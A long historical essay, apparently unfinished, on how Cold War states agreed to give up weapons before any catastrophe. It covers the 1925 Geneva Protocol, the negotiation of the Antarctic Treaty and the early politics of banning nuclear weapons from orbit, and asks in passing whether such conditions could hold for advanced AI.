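# Arms restraint agreed before any catastrophe, from the Antarctic Treaty to the Biological Weapons Convention

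## What does it mean to give up a weapon before a catastrophe?

Between 1959 and 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other states gave up three military options by treaty. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 closed a continent to military activity. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons from orbit. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 outlawed making or keeping weapons that spread disease, three years after President Richard Nixon had renounced them for the United States alone. The governments agreed to each treaty without first living through the disaster that the weapon might have caused, although it is debatable how far the dangers were only foreseen rather than already experienced.

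In all three decisions, rival governments gave up weapons they could have had, in the middle of the Cold War. What made that possible, and do the same conditions hold for advanced artificial intelligence, where governments again face warnings of harms far larger than any so far?

### Terms

*Arms restraint* is a state's decision, alone or by agreement, not to build, keep, place or use a weapon it could have. By 1967, for example, both superpowers had the warheads and rockets to station a bomb in orbit, and both promised not to. A country that cannot build a weapon gives up much less by renouncing it.

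An *anticipated danger* is a harm that decision-makers expect from a weapon but have not suffered on a large scale. Nobody had put nuclear weapons in Antarctica in the 1950s, but the Federation of American Scientists' history of the treaty describes the empty continent as a potential future site for them. A *warning event* is an accident, test or small use that shows part of a danger without being the feared catastrophe. German guns fired shells of chemical irritants at Neuve-Chapelle in October 1914, six months before the first devastating gas attack. The shells had little effect, according to *Gas Warfare*, an entry in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

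*Unilateral renunciation* means giving up a weapon without waiting for a rival to do the same. Nixon did this on 25 November 1969, when he unconditionally renounced all methods of biological warfare without a matching Soviet promise.

*Verification* is how parties check that others keep an agreement. Article VII of *The Antarctic Treaty* (United Nations, 1961) gives observers from the participating states "complete freedom of access at any time" to every part of the continent. *National technical means* are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, which it uses to check a rival without entering its territory. In 1963 the United States supported a UN resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit, even though it had no verification clause. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* explains that the United States did so because it judged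 its space-tracking systems good enough to detect launches and orbiting devices.

*Deterrence* is the prevention of an attack by the threat of retaliation. The U.S. Department of State's history of the 1972 treaty, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*, notes that many states kept chemical weapons so that an enemy considering a gas attack would have to expect one in return. Deterrence is a large part of why restraint is difficult, since a state that gives up a weapon also gives up the threat to reply in kind.

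### A ban after the fact: the Geneva Protocol of 1925

The more familiar order of events is mass suffering first and a ban afterwards, and the standard example is poison gas.

Governments had tried to prevent gas warfare. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, they declared against projectiles meant to spread asphyxiating gases, but the declaration did not hold. At Ypres in Belgium, on 22 April 1915, German soldiers opened cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the cloud over British, Canadian, French and Algerian troops, a method that used no projectiles. The British used the same method at Loos in September. Later in the war, artillery and mortars delivered most of the gas, using the kind of projectiles the declaration had covered.

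Estimates of the toll vary. 1914-1918-online gives about 496,000 killed and wounded for France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, the four countries with the most dependable figures, and warns that all such data are inaccurate. That count leaves out Russia, among others. For the whole war, the OPCW (2015), which oversees today's ban on chemical weapons, puts casualties at over a million and deaths at nearly 100,000.

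Even after this, the law changed slowly. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) traces the debate over gas through the League of Nations, which the victors founded in 1919. The League's military advisers concluded in 1920 that gas was cruel, but no crueller than certain other methods if armies used it only against combatants. They also held that limiting peacetime production would not restrict the use of gas in war. A treaty that five naval powers signed at Washington in 1922 outlawed gas, but it never came into force because France objected to its clauses on submarines.

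Delegates met at Geneva in May 1925 to discuss the arms trade. The United States proposed banning the export of war gases. Countries without a chemical industry saw that this would leave them at the mercy of countries that had one. Many of the chemicals also had both civilian and military uses, so customs officers would have had no good way to tell a weapon from an industrial good. The delegates came to believe that a trade ban was of little value unless everyone also gave up using gas, and on 17 June they signed a protocol, barely a page long, that banned its use.

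The protocol is the best-known ban adopted after the fact, but one of the two weapons it named, "bacteriological methods of warfare", was still an anticipated danger. Scientists whom the League consulted had reported in 1924 that such weapons had played no part in the war. They struggled to see a military use for typhus, cholera or plague, because an army could neither measure nor confine the spread of the germs, though they thought scientific progress might yet produce a formidable weapon. Poland still wanted germs included in the ban. When the drafters left them out, the Polish delegate, General Kazimierz Sosnkowski, warned the conference of epidemics that nobody could limit once they had begun. His American counterpart, Theodore Burton, had no instructions on the subject and accepted the amendment on the spot.

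The catastrophe did not produce a strict treaty either. The protocol prohibited use but let states develop, make and stockpile the weapons. It bound parties only towards one another, and a state attacked with gas could answer with gas, as Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others spelled out in reservations. The U.S. Department of State's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use in War of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other Gases* records that Italy, a party, used gas in Ethiopia, and that the belligerents of the Second World War generally observed the ban. Deterrence may have contributed as much as law to that restraint. In June 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use such weapons unless its enemies used them first. The United States was not a party at the time. Opponents had lobbied hard against the protocol in 1926, the Senate did not vote on it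 then, and the United States ratified it only in 1975.

Around 100,000 deaths from gas led to a promise not to use it first. The treaties of 1959 to 1972, with no comparable death toll behind them, went further and forbade states to place a weapon in a given region or to have it at all. Mass suffering does not seem to be necessary for a ban, and it did not make the gas ban strict. But early agreement can fail, as the Hague declaration did once a great power saw an advantage in using gas.

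### The Cold War and the three agreements

The later treaties came out of a rivalry between two nuclear powers that expected the worst of each other. The United States had tested its first atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949, and by the late 1950s both were developing missiles that could reach the other's cities. Disarmament proposals repeatedly stalled over inspection. The United States would not give up a major weapon without inspection to show that the Soviet Union had done the same, and the Soviet Union called inspection espionage. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed President Dwight Eisenhower's 1955 offer to open both countries to aerial photography as espionage too. The dispute also affected the Geneva Protocol. In 1952 the Soviet Union asked the UN Security Council to call on all states to ratify it. The U.S. Department of State records that the United States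 was unwilling to prohibit any weapon of mass destruction without "effective safeguards", and the resolution failed with one vote in favour and ten abstentions. In the same period, the Communist side in the Korean War accused American forces of using biological weapons and rejected American proposals for an international investigation. In 1957 the United States proposed international verification of the testing of space objects. The Soviet Union, which was then testing its first intercontinental missile and preparing to launch the first satellite, did not accept.

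The treaty texts, and the histories that the U.S. Department of State published with them, give the following sequence:

- 1 December 1959: twelve states sign the Antarctic Treaty in Washington.
- 22 September 1960: Eisenhower proposes to the UN General Assembly that the principles of the Antarctic Treaty apply to outer space.
- 23 June 1961: the Antarctic Treaty enters into force.
- 19 September 1963: the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, tells the General Assembly that Moscow wants an agreement against nuclear weapons in orbit.
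- 17 October 1963: the General Assembly unanimously calls on all states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space.
- 16 June 1966: the United States and the Soviet Union each submit a draft space treaty.
- 27 January 1967: the Outer Space Treaty opens for signature. It enters into force on 10 October.
- 10 July 1969: Britain submits a draft convention on biological weapons alone, separate from chemical ones.
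- 25 November 1969: Nixon renounces biological weapons.
- 14 February 1970: the White House extends the renunciation to toxins, poisons that living organisms produce.
- 30 March 1971: the Soviet Union and its allies drop their demand for a joint ban on chemical and biological weapons.
- 10 April 1972: the Biological Weapons Convention opens for signature.
- 22 January 1975: President Gerald Ford ratifies both the convention and the fifty-year-old Geneva Protocol.
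- 26 March 1975: the convention enters into force.

| | Antarctic Treaty | Outer Space Treaty | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests south of 60° South; any nuclear explosion there | Nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on celestial bodies or stationed elsewhere in space; military bases and weapons tests on the Moon and other celestial bodies | Developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping biological agents and toxins for non-peaceful purposes, and the means to deliver them |
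| Did the weapon exist at signature? | Nuclear weapons existed, but none were in Antarctica | Nuclear weapons existed, but none were in orbit | Yes: the United States had a working arsenal when Nixon renounced it in 1969, and was disposing of it |
| Who could check? | Observers from the participating states, anywhere and at any time, on the ground and from the air | For orbit, each state with its own sensors; on the Moon and other celestial bodies, visitors from other parties after advance notice | No inspectors; a party could complain to the UN Security Council, where both superpowers held a veto |
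| Entry into force | 23 June 1961 | 10 October 1967 | 26 March 1975 |

Giving up a weapon can mean agreeing not to put it somewhere or getting rid of stocks that already exist. In Antarctica and in orbit there was nothing to remove. Diplomats came to call such agreements "nonarmament" treaties, and the Federation of American Scientists says they rest on the premise that it is easier to keep weapons out of a place than to remove them later. The United States, however, already had stocks of biological agents and a programme to develop more, so Nixon had to order the Department of Defense to plan their disposal. When he sent the Biological Weapons Convention to the Senate in August 1972, he called it the first agreement since the Second World War to eliminate a whole class of weapons from national arsenals. His government had already decided on its own to give up these weapons in 1969, so that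 decision needs more explaining than the American signature of 1972.

All three agreements also covered only certain places or one kind of weapon, and they left the superpowers able to destroy each other. Ballistic missiles pass through space on the way to their targets, but the Outer Space Treaty does not prohibit launching them, even with nuclear warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*. Chemical weapons stayed legal to own in 1972, and the Biological Weapons Convention allows work with dangerous microbes for protective and other peaceful purposes. Much of the later trouble over compliance involved this permitted work.

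The Biological Weapons Convention dealt with a real arsenal but had no inspectors. The Antarctic Treaty gave the fullest rights of inspection, even though there were no weapons on the continent. When it signed the treaty in 1959, the Soviet Union accepted a kind of foreign inspection in Antarctica that it refused at home.

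## Why did twelve states agree to keep weapons out of Antarctica?

In the mid-1950s seven states claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Chile, France, New Zealand and Norway. The Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped, and in 1952 an Argentine party fired warning shots at a British party at Hope Bay. The United States and the Soviet Union made no claims and recognised none, but reserved the right to make claims later.

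No state had tested a nuclear weapon in Antarctica or planned to, but people had begun to imagine it. Walter Sullivan, the science editor of *The New York Times*, wrote in December 1954 that the continent would suit such tests, because it had no native population and the snow would preserve the traces for study. By March 1955 many people in Santiago believed that the United States had built a bomb too powerful to test anywhere else. A retired Chilean colonel predicted contamination, hurricanes and tidal waves. *Cold Calculations* (Musto, 2018), an archival study of how the continent became free of nuclear weapons, collects these rumours.

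### India's proposal of 1956

In February 1956 India proposed an international, demilitarised Antarctica with a ban on nuclear tests and explosions. Several states were preparing large expeditions, and Indian officials suspected a military interest behind them. They also feared that a nuclear explosion could dislodge the polar ice and stop the monsoon.

American officials knew of no scientific evidence for the fear about the climate, and they disliked India's proposal for other reasons. It might restrict what the United States could do in Antarctica later, and a vote against the Argentine and Chilean claims could turn Latin American governments against the United States at the United Nations. But voting against India would suggest that the United States wanted to test bombs in Antarctica. The Americans told India privately that they had no such plans "at present", though they doubted that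 this would satisfy anyone. Under pressure from the states with claims, India never brought the proposal to the General Assembly. The 1959 treaty banned the explosions India had wanted to ban, but India did not take part in negotiating it.

### The International Geophysical Year

The expeditions that worried India were for the International Geophysical Year, a programme of shared research on the Earth that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Sixty-seven countries took part, twelve of them in Antarctica. The claimants set their disputes aside while it lasted. American meteorologists spent a winter at Mirny, the Soviet station, and Soviet meteorologists spent one at Little America, the American station, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It was unclear what would happen when the programme and the truce ended on 31 December 1958.

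The US government had thought about Antarctica for years without much urgency. Dobransky's *The Eisenhower Administration's Formulation of U.S. Antarctic Policy, 1953-1959* follows the debate through declassified papers. The policy Eisenhower approved in July 1954 described the continent as having "little or no present economic value and only remote strategic significance", but added that new knowledge or technology might change this.

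In September 1955 the Soviet Union announced its own Antarctic expedition. Harold Stassen, Eisenhower's adviser on disarmament, warned the Soviets would never leave once they arrived, and wanted the United States to announce a claim first. The State Department also leaned toward a claim. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, preferred to wait, because a broad claim could start quarrels over land of little value. In January 1956 Eisenhower asked Alan Waterman, the head of the National Science Foundation, what the country would gain from a claim. Waterman admitted very little was known about the continent's resources. Eisenhower decided to reserve American rights and sound out friendly governments about running the area jointly.

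By April 1957 the Defense Department had changed its position and wanted a U.S. claim in Antarctica, larger than the one the State Department had in mind. Robert Cutler, Eisenhower's national security adviser, wrote that no claim would keep the Soviet Union out, because only force could do that.

### The Joint Chiefs and the State Department

By the start of 1958, the military and the State Department had roughly switched positions. The military wanted to claim territory. The State Department now preferred an international regime, and its special adviser on Antarctica, Paul Daniels, wanted it to include the Soviet Union.

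The State Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff met on 10 January. According to the department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958), Admiral Arleigh Burke, who led the Navy, worried about its spending at McMurdo, in the sector New Zealand claimed. He feared that the United States was "building a house on someone else's lot".

They met again a fortnight later, and the State Department's memorandum of that discussion (1958) sets out the disagreement more fully. Burke wanted to claim every area to which the United States had any legitimate title. He distrusted an agreement with the Soviet Union because, he said, Americans kept their agreements and the Soviets did not. Daniels replied that the Soviets would probably keep their bases whatever happened, and would try harder to strengthen their position if others left them out. He added that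 under a joint regime the United States could at least observe them. One general suggested applying the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of keeping outside powers out of the Western Hemisphere, but Daniels pointed out that much of Antarctica lies in the Eastern Hemisphere.

The dispute reached the president on 6 March, at a meeting of the National Security Council, his senior committee on foreign and military policy. According to the minutes (National Security Council, 1958), Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said he had at first wanted to claim land and exclude the Soviet Union, as the Joint Chiefs did. He had come to think that most of the other countries would not support exclusion, and he saw no way to remove the Soviets without force. He argued that demilitarising the whole area would meet the legitimate American aims. Admiral Burke objected that the Soviet Union would use the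 plan as propaganda and might propose the same scheme for other parts of the world. Eisenhower pointed out that Burke had not dealt with the problem of a Soviet base that only force could remove. Burke replied that he doubted bases in Antarctica were feasible at all.

The council adopted the State Department's policy. The military had lost an argument about territory and the Soviet Union's standing, but nobody at the meeting defended a plan to put American weapons in Antarctica. Such weapons had no *constituency*, meaning no service, firm or agency that stood to gain from them and would fight for them inside the government.

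Herman Phleger, who led the American delegation in 1959, later recalled that missiles with a range of 2,500 miles, fired from Antarctica, could have reached southern Africa, South America, Australia and New Zealand. He thought this had given the negotiations great urgency. In *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, Musto (2019) also names the fear that the Soviet Union might soon deploy nuclear weapons there as part of the American motive. But according to the minutes of March 1958, Dulles told the council that everyone agreed there was no likelihood of military use in the immediate future. He was thinking of the next twenty years or more, and he compared Antarctica with Alaska, whose value few people had seen when the United States bought it. Because the danger was anticipated and distant, the weapons were easy to give up, but governments had little reason to hurry until the end of the Geophysical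 Year approached and gave them a deadline.

### The invitation

On 24 March 1958 the State Department sent a diplomatic note proposing a conference to write a treaty for the peaceful use of Antarctica. It went to eleven governments: the seven claimants, Belgium, Japan, South Africa and the Soviet Union. All eleven accepted the formal invitation that followed, which was dated 2 May according to Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Concerning the Antarctic Treaty* (1959).

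The official reason for choosing these states was that they had done the most in Antarctica during the Geophysical Year. Musto found another reason, which was that negotiating outside the United Nations let the United States keep the non-aligned countries of Asia and Africa, and every communist state except the Soviet Union, out of the decision. Daniels particularly wanted to exclude the People's Republic of China, though he hoped the treaty would influence its conduct.

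Preparatory talks lasted about a year and barely touched on nuclear explosions, partly because some representatives feared the subject would cause a deadlock before the conference could meet.

### Peaceful use, frozen claims and open inspection

The conference opened in Washington on 15 October 1959 and ended with the signing of the treaty on 1 December. Four of the treaty's articles contain most of the bargain.

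Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and bans "any measures of a military nature", but it allows military personnel and equipment to support research, as the US Navy was already doing. Burke had seen in January 1958 that military and civilian uses would be hard to separate, remarking that an air force could readily take over a civilian airfield. A general at the same meeting suggested banning only "purely military purposes", and the treaty takes much the same approach.

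Article IV freezes territorial claims. A state that signs does not give up its own claim or recognise anyone else's. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. This removed much of the reason to compete for territory, because before 1959 a new station could serve as evidence of sovereignty, and American officials had planned expeditions partly for that purpose.

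Article VII grants an unrestricted right of inspection. Article V, which caused most of the trouble, bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste.

The Soviet Union accepted inspection in Antarctica under Article VII, although it called inspection on its own territory espionage. Western delegates found Soviet motives at the conference hard to read, so the reasons have to be inferred from the circumstances. An inspector in the Soviet Union might have found missile sites and weapons factories, while an inspector at Mirny would find a research station on land that Australia claimed. Inspection was also mutual, and British diplomats thought the Soviets feared that the Americans might disguise a weapons test in Antarctica as a peaceful explosion. If so, the right to visit American stations was useful to them. Signing also made the Soviet Union an equal partner in running a continent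 from which the U.S. Joint Chiefs had hoped to exclude it.

The timing helped, because Khrushchev had visited the United States in September and relations were unusually good for a few months. Sir Esler Dening, the head of the British delegation, thought such Soviet tolerance and cooperation must be rare at recent conferences. But the Soviet Union had not changed its general view of inspection, and it refused unannounced visits when the superpowers negotiated over the Moon and other celestial bodies a few years later.

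### The dispute over peaceful nuclear explosions

Every delegation agreed from the start that Article I would ban nuclear weapons tests. They disagreed about *peaceful nuclear explosions*, which are set off for science or engineering rather than to use or test a weapon.

American interest in such explosions was strong in the late 1950s. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear programme, set up Project Plowshare to develop them. Enthusiasts hoped to dig canals and harbours, reach minerals and even melt ice caps, once scientists had invented "clean" explosives that released no dangerous radioactivity. The commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, also expected the project to make world opinion friendlier to weapons tests.

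The State Department had told its delegation to avoid an express ban on nuclear weapons, reasoning that the general rule of peaceful use already covered them. On 19 October the Argentine delegate, Adolfo Scilingo, who was concerned about fallout over the Southern Hemisphere, surprised the conference by proposing to ban nuclear explosions for any purpose. Phleger, who chaired the conference and led the American delegation, answered that a ban would restrict the freedom of research that the treaty was supposed to protect. He wanted to leave the matter to the nuclear test ban talks then under way in Geneva. Britain, France and, for the moment, the Soviet Union sided with him, and Argentina withdrew the proposal the next day.

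The southern delegations kept raising the issue of nuclear explosions. Australia said winds from Antarctica would quickly carry fallout over millions of its people, although it was letting Britain test nuclear weapons on Australian soil. Chile thought it contradictory for a conference on peaceful use to leave open the possibility of deadly explosions. When the Americans suggested passing the question to other international bodies, the Australian foreign minister, Richard Casey, refused to hand on "a matter of vital concern" without discussing it.

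On 28 October Argentina and Australia offered a compromise under which a state could set off a peaceful explosion or dump radioactive waste only after notifying and consulting the others. The United States accepted this because consultation gave nobody a veto. Only the Soviet Union objected. Its delegates argued that nobody could tell a peaceful explosion from a weapons test, so the exception would contradict the ban on tests in Article I. One of them, Grigory Tunkin, said he could not understand why countries that feared explosions were proposing to authorise them. The Soviet delegates would accept either a ban on all explosions or no article on the subject.

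Tunkin's argument was good because a ban on all nuclear explosions is a *bright line*, a rule whose breach is easy to recognise. Under the compromise, an inspector who found a crater would have had to judge what its makers had intended.

President Arturo Frondizi of Argentina told Maurice Bernbaum, an American diplomat in Buenos Aires, that the safeguards in the compromise were perfectly satisfactory, but his foreign ministry disagreed. Officials there told Bernbaum that Argentines were still alarmed by the Argus tests, in which the United States had exploded nuclear weapons high above the South Atlantic in 1958, and by reports of fallout from the Pacific and Siberia. Elections were due in March, and the opposition could use the issue. Bernbaum suspected that the ministry and the armed forces had stirred up some of the public alarm themselves. On 10 November the Argentine Congress resolved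 that no nuclear explosion should take place in Antarctica, and the next day the Argentine delegation in Washington moved for a permanent ban.

The Soviet position kept changing. On 11 November the delegation said it could allow an exception if every party with a vote under the treaty consented beforehand. This amounted to a Soviet veto, which the United States had refused in disarmament agreements since 1946. Phleger was visibly angry. But an American science adviser, Larkin Farinholt, warned that the United States might soon appear to be fighting for the right to explode nuclear devices in Antarctica, and the State Department allowed Phleger to accept. Then, on 17 November, the Soviets proposed a complete ban that would give way to any later international agreement on nuclear energy that all twelve states had joined, although they had earlier rejected a similar idea from Australia. A stunned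 silence followed, and Dening reported to London that the deadlock was complete.

Phleger gave way on 24 November, accepting the ban "solely for the sake of obtaining a treaty", as he explained. The Soviets then wavered over the clause on later agreements, which had come from their own proposal. According to the Australian delegation, they accepted it only when Tunkin faced a vote of eleven to one. On 28 November all twelve delegations agreed on Article V. The Federation of American Scientists' history mentions no insurmountable conflicts at the conference, and the delegations did resolve this one, but three days before the agreement American officials still suspected that the Soviet Union was using the nuclear question to kill the treaty.

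Musto finds several reasons for the American retreat. State Department officials realised late that the Atomic Energy Commission had never shown any special interest in Antarctic explosions. Project Plowshare had no plans for any, and Article I would have barred the Defense Department from conducting them. The officials also had to weigh the treaty's value as propaganda, its benefits for allies in the south, and the harm to America's reputation if it refused the kind of inspected disarmament it always asked for. They also decided that a ban on an uninhabited continent would not affect nuclear weapons in Europe or elsewhere.

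### What each side gave up

The United States gave up the right to build military bases and set off nuclear explosions in Antarctica, neither of which it had planned to do, and the chance to claim territory there while the treaty lasted. The Joint Chiefs saw only the loss of territorial claims as a real sacrifice. The country kept its existing stations, its military transport and its right to use nuclear power, and gained access to the whole continent without having to settle who owned it.

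The Soviet Union also gave up the chance to claim land and build military bases. Like the United States, it had to open its stations to foreign observers, which was a new concession in principle but exposed little of value. Its programme of peaceful nuclear explosions did not begin until the mid-1960s, so the treaty's ban on nuclear explosions in Antarctica did not interrupt any such work in 1959.

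The states with territorial claims gave up more than the other states. Australia had to accept Soviet stations in its sector, and Argentina and Chile could no longer hope to make others leave theirs. In exchange, they kept their claims on paper, and the ban on nuclear explosions calmed fears at home that freezing the claims had been a mistake. Argentina also wanted the nuclear ban to cover the high seas as far north as 60° South, but dropped the idea under American pressure.

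Under the Antarctic Treaty, no government dismantled a weapon or cancelled a programme. Each gave up possible future advantages in exchange for its rivals doing the same. The treaty is good evidence that rivals can agree to leave a military option unused, but weaker evidence that they would do so when one of them already wants the option badly.

### The Senate

The treaty still met resistance in Washington. At a public hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 14 June 1960, several witnesses called it a "giveaway" to the Soviet Union, as the New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *Antarctic Treaty* (1960). Senator Clair Engle of California deplored the equal position it gave the Soviets and wanted the United States to claim 80 per cent of the continent instead. Senator Ernest Gruening of Alaska opposed ratification and asked his colleagues to at least wait for the next administration.

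Engle also objected to the nuclear ban. He argued that Antarctica was remote enough to make a good test site and that nuclear explosions might open harbours or melt the ice cap. Phleger, who had resisted the ban for five weeks, now defended it, citing the environmental risks for the Southern Hemisphere and the treaty's value as a precedent for disarmament.

The committee approved the treaty unanimously on 21 June, but the full Senate was less certain. On 10 August Engle moved to postpone the matter until January 1961 and lost by 29 votes to 56, as Voteview's *86th Congress > Senate > Vote 389* shows. The same split on the treaty itself would have left it one vote short of the required two-thirds of senators present. The Senate did approve it, and the United States ratified it on 18 August.

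### Has the promise held?

The Federation of American Scientists lists Argentina, Australia, Britain, New Zealand, the Soviet Union and the United States as having used the right of inspection by the mid-1990s. It records seven American inspections between 1971 and 1989, all of which included Soviet facilities. The 1985 team visited British, Soviet, Chinese, Argentine, Chilean and Polish stations on and around the Antarctic Peninsula. The list also includes an inspection of eight sites in February 1995, the tenth since 1963, apparently counting only American inspections. The observers found no weapons, military activities or prohibited nuclear work.

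There are no known violations of the treaty, but compliance was not tested severely. Inspectors could go anywhere at any time, yet the United States sent them only every two to six years, to a handful of stations each time. States probably complied at least as much because they had no strong reason to cheat as because of the inspections.

Observers have the most difficulty judging *dual-use* equipment, which serves both civilian and military purposes. Since Article I permits military staff and machinery, the presence of a transport aircraft or a runway does not in itself violate the treaty. An inspector can establish what a station contains but may not be able to tell how its owner would use it in a war. Greater access does not remove this problem, which the Joint Chiefs had raised before the negotiations began. The treaty also does not affect rights on the high seas, so vessels carrying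 nuclear weapons may pass through the Southern Ocean.

The treaty allowed nuclear power, and the worst nuclear trouble on the continent came from a reactor that the United States ran at McMurdo from 1962 to 1972. It had 438 recorded malfunctions. After an inspection in 1972 found cracks, the Americans took it apart and shipped it home, and later removed contaminated soil. The negotiators had nearly lost the treaty over the option of peaceful nuclear explosions, which had little practical success anywhere. Scientists never developed a clean explosive, and the method proved too expensive for civil engineering.

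### A model that its authors had not intended

The American government at first saw the treaty as a special case, and liked the idea that rules for an isolated continent would not affect disarmament talks elsewhere. Other delegations were more ambitious. The Argentines spoke of "principles and precedents of historical significance". By the Senate hearings, Phleger was also calling the treaty a precedent for disarmament and the law of space.

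Later negotiators borrowed selectively from the Antarctic Treaty. American and Soviet officials cited it when they drafted the Seabed Treaty of 1971, which also covered an uninhabited place. Musto notes that Latin American diplomats, whose 1967 treaty kept nuclear weapons out of a populated region, were less impressed by a ban in an area "of eternal snow".

The closest copy of the Antarctic ban was the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which applied it to the Moon and other celestial bodies in almost the same words. The Pentagon had tried to prevent this in 1959, when it told the State Department that it could accept the Antarctic Treaty only if the treaty set no precedent for outer space.

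## Why did the United States and the Soviet Union agree to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit?

The Pentagon got its way only briefly. On 22 September 1960, less than ten months after the Antarctic Treaty was signed, Eisenhower asked the UN General Assembly to apply the treaty's principles to outer space. He insisted on "appropriate verification" through the United Nations, as Porteous notes in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (2025).

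Western governments proposed inspection in space in 1957, without success, and continued to want it. Between 1959 and 1962 they included a ban on orbital weapons in successive plans for "general and complete disarmament", which would abolish nearly all weapons in stages.

The Soviet Union also included space in its own plans for general disarmament, but it would not make a separate agreement on space. According to the U.S. Department of State, Moscow also wanted the United States to give up the foreign bases where it kept short- and medium-range missiles. The Western powers replied that this would upset the military balance. By early 1962 both sides supported a ban on bombs in orbit, but only as part of a scheme that one American official called "pie-in-the-sky", according to Buono's history of American space policy, *The Province of All Mankind* (2025).

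### Why orbital bombs were a poor weapon

An orbital bomb is a nuclear warhead that circles the Earth until its owners order it down. By 1962 American officials had little doubt that either superpower could build one, but it would have been a worse weapon than the missiles both countries already had.

A satellite in low orbit travels at nearly eight kilometres a second. To drop a bomb straight down, a rocket would have to cancel almost all of that speed. Robert Buchheim of the Rand Corporation, a research institute that worked for the government, told Congress that this would take a prohibitive amount of propulsion. He wrote that the task became reasonable if the warhead could come down over several thousand miles. But on such a long descent, a small error in the timing or force of the braking rocket grows into a large miss.

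A satellite also comes within reach of a particular city only a few times a day, because it circles the Earth in about ninety minutes while the planet turns underneath. To threaten that city at every moment, a government would need many satellites, each expensive to launch and out of reach of a repair crew. A missile in a silo can be launched at any time and arrive in about half an hour, and its crew can receive orders by cable. A satellite has to receive orders by radio, possibly while it is on the far side of the world, and a fault could bring a live warhead down anywhere along its path. Unlike a submarine, it cannot be hidden, because a rival with good radar can work out its orbit.

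The CIA came to a similar judgement in 1962. According to Buono, it estimated that until the end of the decade orbital weapons would be less accurate, slower to react, more limited in their choice of targets and more vulnerable than ordinary long-range missiles. The agency thought the Soviet Union might put one in orbit anyway for propaganda.

Some Americans favored putting nuclear weapons in orbit, arguing that they would need few people and no large bases and would be hard for an enemy to destroy in a surprise attack. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on nuclear strategy, blamed the public outcry against the idea on "intellectual laziness". He argued that bombs in orbit might strengthen deterrence if they made Khrushchev less sure that he could get away with a surprise attack.

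In 1958 two Air Force generals, Curtis LeMay and Donald Putt, asked for research on orbital bombs to begin immediately. Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, declared the Air Force "out of line" and forbade it to consider such weapons in its plans. Eisenhower allowed preliminary studies, but no American design got beyond paper. Unlike weapons in Antarctica, orbital bombs had supporters, but Quarles had overruled them before diplomats began negotiating.

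### Spy satellites and Kennedy's question

In the spring of 1962, President John F. Kennedy was more worried about American spy satellites than about weapons in orbit. The United States had been photographing the Soviet Union from orbit since 1960. The programme was so secret that the government did not admit the existence of the agency in charge, the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), until 1992. On 26 May Kennedy issued *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (1962), which told the State Department to form a committee on negotiations about space. He wanted a position that would let the United States keep working for disarmament without "compromising highly classified programs".

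At the disarmament talks in Geneva that spring, Canada's foreign minister had just made the question urgent by proposing a ban on nuclear weapons in space that would not have to wait for general disarmament. He had not consulted the United States.

The committee at first recommended "firm opposition" to such a ban because it did not provide for inspection. Yet defense officials feared that inspection would expose U.S. spy satellites, since a foreign inspector would have to examine a satellite before launch to make sure it carried no bomb. The committee also doubted that existing instruments could detect a small warhead, and the United States had no way to detect one already in orbit.

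The U.S. Department of State's *Record of Action at the 502d Meeting of the National Security Council* (10 July 1962) sets out the resulting policy. Officials were to avoid the word "reconnaissance" in public and speak of "observation" or "photographic" satellites. They were to refuse inspection before launch, except in some specific disarmament agreements. A ban on orbital weapons remained part of general disarmament, with advance notice and inspection of every launch. The United States made inspection a condition of the ban even though it could expose American reconnaissance satellites.

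In a memo that July to Dean Rusk, his secretary of state, Kennedy asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection in every area of disarmament. He wanted his advisers to study a "declaratory" ban, a public promise that would not be legally binding. Each side would use its own technical means to check that the other was complying. If nothing better was possible, he wrote, such a ban "might be in our interest".

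Accounts differ on how boldly Kennedy acted. Porteous writes that he rejected the unanimous recommendation of his advisers. She dates the committee to March 1962 and says the administration was then facing Soviet propaganda about Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test in space. But the test took place in July, and the memorandum that created the committee is dated 26 May. Buono writes that the committee's members disagreed, and that Kennedy was ready to take its advice but first wanted to hear about an option it had not fully examined.

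The decision fits Buono's version better. Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, announced it in a memo to the Secretary of State and others on 2 October 1962. Kennedy had read a report on the views of his senior arms control officials, along with comments from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and approved the report's recommendations. He had asked for a second look and received advice he could accept, though not from the military.

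The Joint Chiefs thought that orbital weapons might soon compete with missiles on land and in submarines. They argued that a ban would hamper American military programmes in space, set a precedent for arms control without inspection, and let the Soviet Union secretly develop an orbital weapon without fearing that the Americans would overtake it. The CIA feared that Soviet negotiators would try to extend the ban to spy satellites.

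Kennedy had reasons to want the ban even if nobody could fully check it. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences paper *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* stresses the political trouble that Soviet nuclear weapons would have caused by constantly passing overhead. A ban could also help protect American photographic satellites. That summer Kennedy told officials to explain that military uses of space were not necessarily aggressive. If governments agreed that bombs in orbit were aggressive, a military satellite that only took photographs would look peaceful by comparison.

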